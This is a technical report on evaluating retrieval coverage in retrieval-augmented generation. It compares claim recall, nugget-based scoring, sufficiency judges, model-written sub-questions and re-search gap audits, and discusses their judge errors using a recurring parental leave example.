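Ru and colleagues tested the measure on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas, with 20 passages per question. Replacing keyword search with an embedding model raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5% and precision from 52.3% to 61.8%. In further tests on three of the areas, they varied how much neighbouring passages overlap in the source text. More overlap raised precision from 69.3% to 71.1% but claim recall only from 77.8% to 78.1%. The additional relevant passages mostly repeated information already in the context.

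Most of the original data sets had only short answers, so GPT-4 expanded many of them into full reference answers. Ru and colleagues kept an expanded answer only if their checker found support for all of its claims in the source passages. Without this filter, a reference answer could contain claims that no document supports, and then even a perfect retriever would score below 1.

The evidence that claim recall is accurate is indirect. The extractor and checker did well on a separate benchmark for detecting hallucinations, but the comparison with human preferences in *RAGChecker* covered finished answers, not retrieved contexts.

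### The Eiffel Tower example

The Ragas documentation includes an example in which context recall should be 0 but is given as 1.0, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The question is where the Eiffel Tower is, and the reference answer is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris." The score should be 0 because the only retrieved passage, "Paris is the capital of France," does not mention the tower.

The judge probably used outside knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location and marked the claim as supported because it was true. It may also have accepted the shared word "Paris" as support. As expected, an older worked example from Ragas marks the claim "Its capital is Paris" as unsupported for a context that describes France without naming its capital.

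Ragas's own tests would not catch the error. One test case pairs the claim that Paris is the capital of France with a context that states only that France is a European country. The code labels this case as one that should score low but sets no upper limit, so a judge that returned 1.0 would pass.

Research on a related task supports the first explanation. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one and told the models to still grade by it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the model would have given. The models could therefore follow the instructions, but often did not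 when the reference contradicted their own answer. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not solve the problem.

These judges wrongly rejected answers and the Ragas judge wrongly accepted a claim, but reliance on prior knowledge can cause both errors. The losses varied widely between judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the main tests. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while a version trained to reason before answering lost 13.8. *Task Matters* (2025), however, suggests that the bias may be stronger in GPT-5.2. Its examples of biased grading come from GPT-4o, and it bases the suggestion about GPT-5.2 on how that model handles conflicting information in other tasks.

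### Testing the judge

The simplest test is to pair each reference answer with the context for a different question. The judge should reject every claim, and the share it accepts is its false-support rate, f. With 100 answers of five claims each, a judge that accepts 50 claims has an f of 0.1. Unrelated contexts are easy to reject, however, so this test may underestimate the rate in real use. For a harder test, the evaluator can remove only the passages that support a claim from a real context.

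False support raises low scores more than high ones. If c is the true coverage and m is the share of supported claims that the judge misses, the expected score is:

Observed coverage = c × (1 − m) + (1 − c) × f

With f at 0.2 and m at 0, A's score rises from 0.40 to 0.52 and B's from 0.80 to 0.84, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. An evaluator who has estimated both error rates can solve the equation for c:

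c = (observed coverage − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

This correction works for averages over many questions, not for single ones, and only if the error rates are similar for all the retrievers.

To check whether prior knowledge is the cause, the evaluator can replace the Eiffel Tower with an invented building in the question and the reference answer, and leave the context unchanged. If the score drops to 0, the judge had relied on prior knowledge. If it stays at 1.0, the judge is accepting weak evidence. A second test changes the context and the reference answer so that both place the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. The judge should accept this claim. If it doesn't, it is grading whether the claim is true instead of whether the context supports it.

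The evaluator can also require the judge to quote the words that support each claim. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use such a prompt in a system that writes reports. The model must return the supporting section of the document, or a confidence of 0 if there is none. A program can then check that the quoted words occur in the passage. The judge could still quote "Paris is the capital of France" as support for the claim about the tower, but a person reading a sample of the quotations would notice the error.

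The risk is larger for questions about public facts, which are common in published benchmarks, than for questions about private documents. A model is unlikely to know, for example, how much notice a particular company requires.

### Nuggets from relevant documents

Required facts can also come from source documents instead of a reference answer. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, the tool that extracted such facts, called nuggets, for the TREC 2024 RAG track. GPT-4o reads the documents that people or UMBRELA have judged at least related to the question. As it reads, it builds and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long. It then labels each nugget vital if a good answer must contain it, or okay if it is worthwhile but not essential. The tool keeps the 20 most important nuggets.

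GPT-4o then labels each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by a text. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully supported. In the track, the texts were the systems' answers, but an evaluator can apply the same prompt to retrieved passages.

Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with scores from NIST assessors for 45 sets of answers. On 36 questions where the assessors had edited a draft list of nuggets and matched the nuggets to the answers by hand, the two rankings of systems agreed closely, with a tau of 0.887. On another 20 questions, where the assessors had written the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727. Part of this difference comes from the smaller number of questions, because tau fell to 0.826 when only 20 of the questions with edited lists were used.

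Agreement on single questions was much weaker. On the questions with edited lists, the average tau per question was 0.490, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the system pairs differently. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o only matched nuggets to answers, using the lists that people had edited. Assessors took about an hour per question to edit a list and about two and a half hours to write one from scratch. The clear improvement justifies an hour of editing per question if an evaluator will use the test set many times. These figures are for answers of at most 400 words, and agreement may differ for retrieved contexts, which can be much longer.

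### Nuggets from Stack Overflow answers

FreshStack takes its nuggets from Stack Overflow questions and their accepted answers. Thakur and colleagues had an expert check the nuggets GPT-4o wrote for 60 questions about LangChain. The expert considered 90.1% of them neither minor nor repetitive and found invented content in only 3.6%. The nuggets had a recall of 96.6% against the key ideas in the accepted answers.

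The links between nuggets and documents were less accurate. For each question, the expert read one document that GPT-4o had marked as supporting a nugget. Of the 60 documents, 71.7% supported the nugget, 11.7% supported it partly and 16.6% did not. The expert did not read any documents that GPT-4o had rejected, so the number of missed links is unknown.

Thakur and colleagues removed 11.8% of the questions because no document supported any of their nuggets, and another 34.2% because at least one nugget had no support. Every remaining nugget has at least one known source. But a nugget may lack support either because the collection doesn't contain the fact or because no search method found it. Removing questions whose facts were in the collection but hard to find makes the test easier, so coverage on the remaining questions may be higher than users would experience.

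### Sub-questions from human summaries

CRUX takes its required facts from human-written summaries, each covering several news articles. Ju and colleagues treat each summary as an ideal answer. The Llama model that later grades the passages reads the summary and writes an open-ended request that the summary would satisfy, along with sub-questions about its main points. The model also rewrites the source articles as passages that make sense on their own. The score excludes sub-questions that no source passage can answer. The result is 150 requests and about 500,000 passages.

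With η as the threshold, the coverage of a retrieved context Z is:

Cov(Z) = |{q ∈ Q : max G(p, q) ≥ η}| ÷ |Q|

Here Q is the set of answerable sub-questions, G(p, q) is the grade of passage p for sub-question q, and the maximum is over all passages in Z.

Ju and colleagues also measure density, which compares coverage with the length of the context. They need an efficient context for comparison, so they rank the relevant passages by how many sub-questions each one answers, then add them in turn until no further passage answers a new sub-question. If Z* is this reference set and T is the number of tokens in a context, then:

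Den(Z) = ( (Cov(Z) ÷ T(Z)) ÷ (Cov(Z*) ÷ T(Z*)) )^w

They set w to 0.5, which takes the square root and so narrows the differences between contexts.

Suppose every passage in the parental leave example has 100 tokens. Z* covers all five facts in four passages, so it has a coverage of 1 and 400 tokens. A covers 0.4 with 500 tokens. Its coverage per token is 0.32 times that of Z*, and its density is the square root of that ratio, 0.57. B covers 0.8 with the same length as A and has a density of 0.80. If the evaluator cuts A down to its first passage, it still covers 0.4 but with only 100 tokens, and its density rises to 1.26. Density is useful only alongside coverage, because this efficient context still lacks three of the five facts.

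The tests in CRUX also indicate how often the judge errs. The model wrote the sub-questions from the summaries, so the summaries should answer all of them. The judge scored the summaries' coverage at 95.3% on one data set and 94.1% on the other. Grading mistakes or badly written questions therefore accounted for about one sub-question in twenty, even with a short, clear text.

For the human check, three annotators read three reports on each of ten requests, one written from the reference passages, one from keyword search results and one from the results of a stronger pipeline. The annotators' coverage scores for the 30 reports had a Spearman rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the model's. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.52). The correlation may be high partly because the reports from the reference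 passages differed so much from the others. On single passages, the model was too strict, as the section on thresholds described. The evidence supports using the model's scores to compare reports more strongly than it supports using them to measure the absolute coverage of a retrieved context.

| Method | Source of the required facts | Text that the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas context recall | Reference answer | Whole context |
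| RAGChecker claim recall | Reference answer | Each passage |
| AutoNuggetizer | Relevant documents | Whole answer |
| FreshStack | Stack Overflow question and answer | Each passage |
| CRUX | Human summary of several articles | Each passage, keeping the best grade |

Coverage scores can become circular, as relevance judgments can, if developers use the evaluator's lists or prompts inside the system being tested. When Dietz and colleagues added a checking step that used prompts from their evaluation tool, the share of citations that supported the sentences they were attached to rose from 0.595 to 0.932. They warn that this overlap may explain the near-perfect score.

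### Judging passages separately or together

Some claims need two passages to support them. Suppose one passage states that permanent staff get 16 weeks of leave, and another states that apprentices count as permanent staff. The claim that apprentices get 16 weeks follows from the two passages together, but not from either alone. A method that grades each passage separately and keeps the best grade, as CRUX does, would count this claim as missing. Ragas gives the judge both passages at once, so it can credit the claim.

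Judging the whole context at once does not show which passage supplied a fact. The result also applies only to that exact context, so the evaluator has to run the judge again after any change to the retriever or the cutoff. An evaluator who labels each passage separately can calculate precision, α-nDCG and coverage at every cutoff without further judging, and can reuse the labels when another retriever returns the same passage.

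For a context of 20 passages and a list of 14 facts, labeling each passage separately takes 280 decisions, while labeling the context as a whole takes 14. FreshStack reduces the number of model calls by putting several passages into each one.

An evaluator can combine the methods by labelling the passages separately and then showing the judge the whole context with only the claims that no single passage supported. In most test sets, few claims will remain at this second step. If the judge now accepts one, either the claim needs several passages or the judge has made a mistake like the Eiffel Tower one, so it is worth having a person read these cases. To see which passages a claim depends on, the evaluator can remove them one at a time and repeat the judgement.

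### Claim size

The size of the claims can change a score as much as switching retrievers can. Ragas has the judge classify each sentence, and a sentence can contain several facts. Suppose the reference answer on parental leave is more compact: "Employees with six months in the job get 16 weeks of leave at 80% of their salary. They must give eight weeks' notice. Parents may split the leave between them." The facts are the same, but the first sentence now combines three of them.

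| Unit | Text that the judge checks | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims | Whole context or each passage | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Three sentences | Whole context | 0 | 0.67 |
| Three sentences | Each passage | 0 | 0.33 |

A's context states the length and pay of the leave but not who qualifies, so a strict judge gives A no credit for the first sentence. A lenient judge might accept the sentence because most of it has support. B's context supports the whole sentence, but the support is split across two passages, so B loses the credit if the judge reads them separately.

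Ragas's older documentation defines the score in terms of sentences, but its worked example splits the single sentence "France is in Western Europe and its capital is Paris" into two statements. The context supports only the first, so the score is 0.5. If the judge had treated the sentence as one unit, the score would have been 0.

Claims can also be too small. If the evaluator splits the notice rule into separate claims for the length of the notice, its written form and the person who receives it, notice counts three times as much as pay. A good rule is for each claim to state one thing that the user would miss if it were left out, and to make sense without the other claims. "It lasts 16 weeks" breaks this rule because the judge can't tell what "it" refers to.

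### Weighting

Plain coverage treats every fact as equally important. To change this, the evaluator gives each fact a weight w_i and sets s_i to 1 if the context supports the fact and to 0 otherwise:

Weighted coverage = Σ w_i s_i ÷ Σ w_i

AutoNuggetizer's main score gives vital nuggets a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. If the length, the pay and who qualifies are vital in the parental leave example, A scores 2/3 and B scores 3/3. If only the length and the pay are vital, both score 1, so the measure can't distinguish them. A compromise is to give the less important facts half weight, which gives A 0.50 and B 0.88 when three facts are vital.

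The result therefore depends on who assigns the labels. On the same questions, GPT-4o labeled 66% to 70% of its nuggets vital, while the assessors labeled 59% to 61% of theirs vital. Pradeep and colleagues give the example of an answer about African rulers' role in the slave trade. They show five nuggets from the automatic list and five from a list that an assessor had edited. With the automatic nuggets and GPT-4o as the judge, the answer contained two of the five nuggets (0.4) and two of the four vital ones (0.5). With the edited nuggets and a human judge, it contained one of the five (0.2), which was the only vital one (1.0). The score over all nuggets fell, while the score over vital nuggets rose. These are samples from longer lists, but they show how much the result for a single question can depend on the list and the judge.

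Scoring also requires choosing how much credit to give partial support. On the edited nuggets, assessors marked 35.6% as fully supported and 6.6% as partly supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2% and 18.7%. If only full support counts, GPT-4o's average score is more than 8 points below the assessors'. If partial support earns half credit, the difference is about 2 points. Half credit therefore makes average scores depend less on the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge marked the right nuggets as supported.

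### Facts missing from the reference answer

A reference answer can be correct but incomplete. If it leaves out the rule on splitting the leave, B gets full coverage, as with the incomplete list of facts in the first section. Checking against the reference answer can't reveal the omission. For example, the 96.6% recall in FreshStack shows that the nuggets cover the accepted answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers contain everything a programmer needed.

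The omission also distorts precision when the same claims define relevance, as in RAGChecker. Suppose a third retriever returns B's passages but replaces the useless one at rank 2 with the passage on splitting the leave. Its true precision is 4/5. But the new passage supports no claim in the incomplete reference answer, so it counts as irrelevant and the retriever scores 3/5, the same as B. Coverage is also the same, at 4/4, so neither metric shows that the third retriever is better.

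An outdated reference answer can reverse a comparison between retrievers. If the company extends the leave to 20 weeks but the reference answer is still 16, a retriever that returns the old policy page will score higher than one that returns the new page, because only the old page supports the 16-week claim. Evaluators should therefore store the date and source documents with each reference answer and review the answer when those documents change.

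To find facts missing from the reference answer, an evaluator can have a judge who does not see that answer grade the passages for relevance, as described earlier. The evaluator then reads the passages graded 2 or 3 that support none of the claims. Some will be grading mistakes, but others will contain a fact that belongs in the reference answer, such as the rule on splitting the leave. Searching with several different retrievers makes finding such a passage more likely. After adding a fact, the evaluator has to score all the retrievers again, because the new claim changes the denominator for each of them.

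## Scoring coverage without any reference

The coverage scores described so far depend on labelled passages, a list of facts or a reference answer, but an evaluator scoring real users' questions usually has none of these. The Ragas documentation states that calculating recall "always requires a reference to compare against". Three methods are meant to work without a reference. A judge can decide whether the context is enough to answer the question, a model can write the list of required facts, or a program can search again for what the first search missed.

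### Asking whether the context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

Judging whether a context is sufficient doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A′ only has to be the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The context can also be wrong. An outdated policy page is sufficient for a question about the length of leave if it gives a length.

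The judge may combine facts from the context but may not guess. If the context states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, the judge can't infer where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to infer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it is enough if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

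To test the idea, people labelled 115 pairs of question and context as sufficient or insufficient without using the correct answers. Many of the insufficient contexts were closely related to the question, which made the test hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model tested, agreed with 93.0% of the labels when its prompt included a worked example and 87.0% when it didn't. A check for whether the correct answer appeared in the context, which requires a reference, agreed with 80.9%. Gemini's precision and recall with the worked example imply that it made eight errors, wrongly judging four contexts sufficient and four insufficient. With so few examples, its true accuracy could be anywhere between about 87% and 96%.

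Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort the questions in three test sets by whether their contexts were sufficient. Leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by chance. In other cases the context supplied some of the facts needed and the model could supply the rest, or the model could answer without the context, or the judge had made a mistake. An insufficient context is a failure of retrieval even when the model answers correctly.

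Retrieved passages also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. When the context was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

### What a sufficiency verdict leaves out

In the parental leave example, a strict judge fails both retrievers, but a lenient one might pass both because "16 weeks at 80% of salary" is a plausible answer to a question about how the policy works. The verdict depends on which facts the judge requires in a complete answer, so the method still relies on a list of required facts, but the list is implicit and nobody can inspect it.

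*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark that grades evidence on a finer, five-level scale, with one level for partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Such a scale could separate A from B, but the evaluator still can't see which facts the judge was looking for.

Judges also do worse on harder questions. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, gave GPT-4o the same task on 11 data sets, and its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. They also found that a model can change its verdict from one run to the next. One question asked how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour. According to the context, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The model judged this sufficient in one run, but insufficient in another because the figure might include other income.

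In their alternative, a small Llama model describes the missing information five times, and a program picks the description most similar to the others. The context counts as sufficient if GPT-4o finds that information in it, and as insufficient otherwise. The table gives the accuracy in percent on four of the data sets.

| Data set | Direct verdict | Missing information, lenient check | Missing information, strict check |
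|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue-Full (multi-step questions) | 59.5 | 72.1 | not reported |
| BBC (news) | 63.9 | 78.8 | not reported |
| SQuAD v2 (short factual questions) | 82.9 | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| FaithEval (contexts without the answer) | 78.1 | 57.6 | 90.2 |

The lenient check accepts reasonable inferences, which helped on complex questions and hurt on the last two data sets. One FaithEval question asks for something that teachers are at high risk for. FaithEval removed the sentence about burnout and labelled the context insufficient, but the remaining text still named stress as an occupational hazard. Whether the lenient check was wrong to accept this context depends on how literally one reads the question. Jain and Garimella introduced the strict check after seeing where the lenient one failed. An evaluator without labels wouldn't know which check to use, and should decide how much inference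 to allow before running the judge.

Describing which facts are missing is useful even when the judge's verdict is uncertain. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that searches in several rounds, returns a yes or no with a short description of each missing fact. For retriever B, that description could be "whether parents may split the leave", which the operator can then search for.

Benchmarks for sufficiency judges compare contexts that support an answer with contexts that don't. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) warns that a judge can exploit any other difference between the two groups. Jain and Garimella created the insufficient contexts in some of their data sets by deleting the supporting passages. If nothing replaces those passages, the insufficient contexts are also shorter, and a judge could score well by using their length.

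### Errors in the share of sufficient contexts

An evaluator can average the verdicts over many questions to estimate how often retrieval succeeds. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with labels on HotpotQA, whose questions each need two paragraphs. Retrieval counted as successful only if both paragraphs were among the top five. The judge, GPT-4o mini, recognised 77% of the successes but also passed 17% to 19% of the failures.

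| Retriever | Success rate from labels | Success rate from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Keyword search | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Most retrievals failed, so even a moderate error rate on failures produced many false passes. According to the human labels, about half of the contexts that the judge passed were failures. The correction for coverage scores in the previous section also works here. For embedding search, it gives (0.26 − 0.17) ÷ (0.77 − 0.17) = 0.15, which matches the rate from the labels. However, estimating the two error rates requires human labels.

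Unmarked duplicates may account for some of the disagreement. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) found that some contexts labeled as misses contained a near-verbatim copy of a marked document under another identifier. The choice of judge matters at least as much. When six models in that study judged the same 858 contexts, one found none sufficient, another found 4.1% sufficient, and four smaller models found between 6.8% and 30.7% sufficient.

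The RAT is a statistical model that combines three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether retrieval succeeded, whether the generating model abstained, and whether the answer was correct. The generating model behaves properly if it answers correctly after a successful retrieval or abstains after a failed one, so measuring proper behavior requires retrieval labels. On Natural Questions with embedding search, three models each answered about 24% of the questions correctly, but they behaved properly on 16%, 41% and 50%.

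The RAT can also combine human labels with labels from an LLM judge. Von Däniken and colleagues started with 200 human-labelled questions and added 5,000 labelled by GPT-4o mini. The 95% interval for the share of proper behaviour narrowed only from 0.094 to 0.080, and the average error hardly changed. Additional human labels were more useful on retrieval than on answers. For estimating proper behaviour, a retrieval label alone provided 58% to 66% of the information in a full pair of labels, compared with 29% to 41% for an answer label alone.

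### Letting a model write the sub-questions

A visible list of required facts solves some of these problems. In *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?*, Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write such lists for 200 complex questions. It split each question into about 20 sub-questions and sorted them into three types. For the question whether fresh or frozen vegetables are healthier, the types look like this:

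| Type | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Central to answering the question | How does freezing affect the nutrients? |
| Background | Helpful context, but optional | What are the common ways to freeze vegetables? |
| Follow-up | Not needed, but a reader might ask it next | How do the cost and taste differ? |

People don't always agree on a sub-question's type. Five annotators sorted 200 sub-questions, and on average each agreed with the majority on 74.6% of them. Agreement was lowest for background sub-questions, at 64.3%. For a question about why the price of natural gas had risen, some annotators classified the sub-question about the current level of reserves as core and others as background. GPT-4 matched the majority on 84.8% when its prompt contained examples.

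GPT-4 then checked whether each passage answered each sub-question and quoted the words that answered it. GPT-4's judgments matched people's in 83 of 100 cases. Xie and colleagues used this method on three commercial answer engines. The figures are percentages of sub-questions.

| Measure | You.com | Perplexity AI | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, covered by the retrieved pages | 65 | 63 | 67 |
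| Background, covered by the retrieved pages | 65 | 58 | 60 |
| Follow-up, covered by the retrieved pages | 40 | 34 | 39 |
| Core, covered by the answer | 42 | 54 | 49 |

About a third of the core sub-questions had no support in the retrieved pages. However, the researchers could collect only the pages that the engines cited, and the engines may have retrieved others. Uncited pages may also explain why the answers covered 7% to 9% of the core sub-questions without any support in the collected pages, but the models could have answered from memory, or the judge could have made mistakes.

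Perplexity had the lowest core coverage in retrieval but the highest in its answers. Retrieval coverage therefore measures what an engine could have used, and the engines differed more in how much of that material they used.

Dividing sub-questions into types also improved predictions of which answers people prefer. On 500 pairs of answers, choosing the one that covered more core sub-questions matched the human preference 78% of the time. A weighted sum matched it 82% of the time, with weights of 1 for core, 0.5 for background and −1 for follow-up sub-questions. Covering follow-up sub-questions made an answer less popular, so it makes little sense to count their answers among the facts a retriever should find. Core coverage is the better main score, with background coverage reported beside it.

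### How the list changes the score

A model-written list is still a reference in Ragas's sense. The method saves people the work of writing one, but the score depends on which facts the model includes. Suppose four models each write a list for the parental leave question, and a third retriever, C, finds the last three facts (who qualifies, notice and splitting the leave) but not the length or the pay.

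| List | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five facts | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Length, pay and who qualifies | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The five facts and three follow-up questions that no passage answers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Length and pay only, written after reading A's passages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The long list lowers every score but keeps the order. The second list reverses the order of A and C because it leaves out two facts that C has and A lacks. The last list leaves out every fact that A missed. A model should therefore write the list from the question alone, without any retrieved passages, and the evaluator should use the same list for every retriever.

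*Clarify-Then-Search*, a benchmark by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses a list of the last kind to measure whether asking the user to clarify a vague query improves a search. A search agent ran once on a clear version of each of the 518 queries, and a model extracted weighted facts from what the agent found. Answers to the vague queries averaged 19.4 out of 100 with one judge model, 27.7 with a second and 32.2 with a third, though all three judges ranked the systems in the same order.

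Models also differ in how finely they split a question. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-CARE, a method that splits only complex questions. Its test set has 567 sub-questions for 320 questions, fewer than two per question, compared with about 20 in the study by Xie and colleagues. The questions in that study were more complex, but this can hardly explain a tenfold difference.

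Scoring with a poor list of sub-questions can be less accurate than scoring with the original question alone. Choi and colleagues compared Q-CARE's relevance score with human judgements, once with sub-questions and once with only the original question. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, splitting the question lowered the correlation from 0.58 to 0.42 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it from 0.51 to 0.64 with an 80-billion-parameter model. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, splitting helped with both models.

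Q-CARE's retrieval scores also don't measure coverage as this report defines it. The method calculates the share of sub-questions that each passage answers, and its main score is the average of these shares. With the five facts as sub-questions, A's passages contain 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1 of them, so the average is 7/25, or 0.28. B's contain 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.16. A scores higher because the average counts a fact again each time another passage repeats it. An evaluator can calculate coverage from the same judgements instead.

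Q-CARE's agreement with human judgements is encouraging but doesn't validate its lists of sub-questions. Its average had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on questions with definite answers and 0.49 on open-ended ones, while the scores from Ragas and RAGChecker reached at most 0.32. But GPT-5 wrote the sub-questions. Annotators confirmed that they split the original questions reasonably and judged which passages answered them, but nobody compared them with sub-questions that people had written independently. The human scores also followed Q-CARE's definitions, which put the other methods at a disadvantage.

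An evaluator can test the lists of sub-questions by having a second model write its own for a sample of questions. If the second model's lists often include core sub-questions that the first model's lack, the coverage scores are too uncertain to report as absolute values. A person should then edit the lists, or the evaluator should report the scores from both sets. As with relevance judges, agreement between two models is weaker evidence.

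### Searching again for what is missing

A model that writes sub-questions doesn't know what the collection contains. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, look for missing facts in the collection itself. Their method, developed at JPMorgan Chase, audits a running system as follows:

1. The system answers the question as usual, and the audit keeps the answer and the retrieved passages.
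2. A model lists the topics in the answer, then adds any that appear only in the passages. This prevents the audit from blaming the retriever for a topic that the generating model left out.
3. The model writes five new questions about relevant topics that are not on the list. Each must contain a name, number or date from the original question or answer.
4. The system's own retriever finds 50 passages for each new question, and the audit discards those it has already seen.
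5. A judge decides whether each remaining passage adds a topic or subtopic, repeats a known one, is irrelevant or contradicts what is known. New topics and subtopics join the list and count as gaps, after a program and a model have merged duplicates.
6. The audit returns to step 3 until a round finds nothing new, or until it reaches three rounds or 50 topics.

For retriever B, the list after step 2 would contain length, pay, who qualifies and notice. If one of the new questions is whether parents may share the leave, the retriever will probably find the missing passage, and the audit records one gap. For retriever A, it could record three gaps.

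A topic is a kind of information that deserves its own paragraph, not a particular value. Defining topics this way keeps the list short but can hide missing details. For example, if the context gives the notice period for permanent staff but not for apprentices, the topic of notice still counts as covered.

### How well the second search works

Joshi and colleagues tested the audit on collections with labelled passages, but the audit did not use the labels. The last column of the table gives the share of passages found by the audit that none of three 500-passage searches (keyword, embedding and a mixture of both) returned.

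| Test set | Passages seen by the audit | Recall of the audit | Best recall reported for one 500-passage search | Missing from all three searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 238 | 0.901 | 0.854 | 10.0 |
| HotpotQA | 249 | 0.888 | 0.872 | 2.5 |
| TREC-COVID | 378 | 0.221 | 0.241 | 21.2 |

Searching with new questions found passages that a deeper search with the original question missed. The advantage was clearest on MuSiQue, where a question can require a chain of up to four facts. On TREC-COVID, which has almost 500 relevant documents per question, the audit found slightly fewer of them than keyword search, but many were documents that keyword search did not find.

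In a deletion test, the researchers removed labelled passages from the initial results for 91 MuSiQue questions. The audit found 98.9% of the removed passages when one was removed per question, 98.4% when up to two were removed, and 100% when all were removed. These three conditions are nearly the same test, because 62 of the questions had only one labelled passage to remove. The test is also easier than real use, where the audit has to find passages the retriever missed. Here, the retriever had already ranked the deleted passages in its top ten for the original question, so a related question was likely to retrieve them again.

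An analysis of the audit's failures supports this concern. In the failed cases on the three multi-step test sets, the audit missed 64 labelled passages. Of these, 61 never appeared among its candidates, so the judge could not accept them. The new questions were usually the cause. In one case, the system's first answer named the wrong actor, and all the new questions that the study shows were about that actor.

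Three annotators also checked whether the recovered passages were useful. They read 123 labelled passages that all three large searches had missed, along with the question and the system's first answer. By majority vote, 78.9% of the passages added relevant information (95% interval 71.5% to 86.2%), and agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa 0.79). However, the annotators compared each passage with the answer, not with the retrieved context, so some of the "new" information may already have been in the context but left out of the answer by the generating model.

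A second check used two live systems at the bank, where no labels exist. Of 180 passages the judge had counted as filling a gap, 73.9% added information to the answer, so about a quarter of the reported gaps were doubtful. The sample contained only passages the judge had accepted, so it can't show how many real gaps the audit missed.

The audit makes roughly 250 to 500 model calls per question, about 97% of them to judge the candidates. It cost $0.59 to $2.05 per question on the test sets. On the live systems, the medians were $1.68 and $1.79, and one long request cost $24.86. Switching from GPT-4.1 to its smaller version cut the cost on HotpotQA from $0.59 to $0.13 and lowered recall by only half a point. Even at the lower cost, the method suits a sample of a few hundred questions before a major change to the search, rather than every user question.

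### Why the gap rate is not one minus coverage

Joshi and colleagues define the gap rate as the number of gaps divided by the number of topics on the final list. If the audit finds exactly the five facts in the parental leave example, the gap rate is 3/5 for A and 1/5 for B, which equals one minus coverage in each case. In practice, the gap rate can be far from one minus coverage.

The average gap rates reported for the live systems, 0.991 and 0.955, don't fit the definition. If they were one minus coverage, retrieval would have found only about 1% and 5% of the information that users needed. In the first system, 189 of 200 questions had a gap rate of exactly 1, which would mean that the first search contributed no topics to them. The other 11 questions could have at most 50 topics each, or 550 in total, yet the first search contributed 1,133. By the study's topic counts, 77% and 78% of the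 topics in the two systems were new.

Even these lower figures don't measure missing coverage. The final list contains whatever relevant topics the audit found, and more questions or a deeper search would tend to make it longer. The audit also doesn't separate core topics from the rest. For the two-word query "idr news", about the Indonesian currency, the first answer covered monetary policy, market pressures and forecasts. The audit added topics such as the debts of property developers and changes to a stock market index. These might interest a user, but an answer without them isn't necessarily incomplete. The limit of 50 topics can also distort the rate, and 40.5% of the questions in the second live system reached that limit.

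The gap rate also hardly separates better retrievers from worse ones. On MuSiQue it averaged 0.838 with keyword search and 0.830 with the stronger combined search, a difference smaller than the variation between identical runs. With ten passages in the initial context, the weaker retriever had the lower gap rate, 0.831 against 0.845. The number of gaps separated the two slightly better, at 4.0 to 4.2 per question for keyword search and 3.6 to 4.0 for combined search. It also rose from 3.6 to between 4.9 and 5.4 in the deletion test, so it can reveal a large loss of passages.

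The list of gaps is therefore more useful than either number. An operator can read it, discard the topics that users don't need and see what the search keeps missing. The researchers also advise treating a five-point fall in recall as a real decline, but measuring recall requires labelled passages, which the live systems don't have.

### Gaps in retrieval and gaps in the collection

Re:CAP can only find information that the collection contains. If the company never wrote down whether parents may split the leave, the audit finds no passage on it and reports no gap. A list of sub-questions would show that the fact is missing from the context, but not whether the retriever could have found it.

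The two methods work well together. For each core sub-question that the context doesn't answer, the evaluator searches the collection with that sub-question, preferably using several retrievers. If a search finds a passage that answers it, the original retrieval missed it. If no search does, the collection probably lacks the answer, but the retrievers may all have missed it, so someone who knows the documents should check before anyone writes a new document. The searches must respect the original user's access rights, because leaving out a document that the user may not read is not a retrieval failure.

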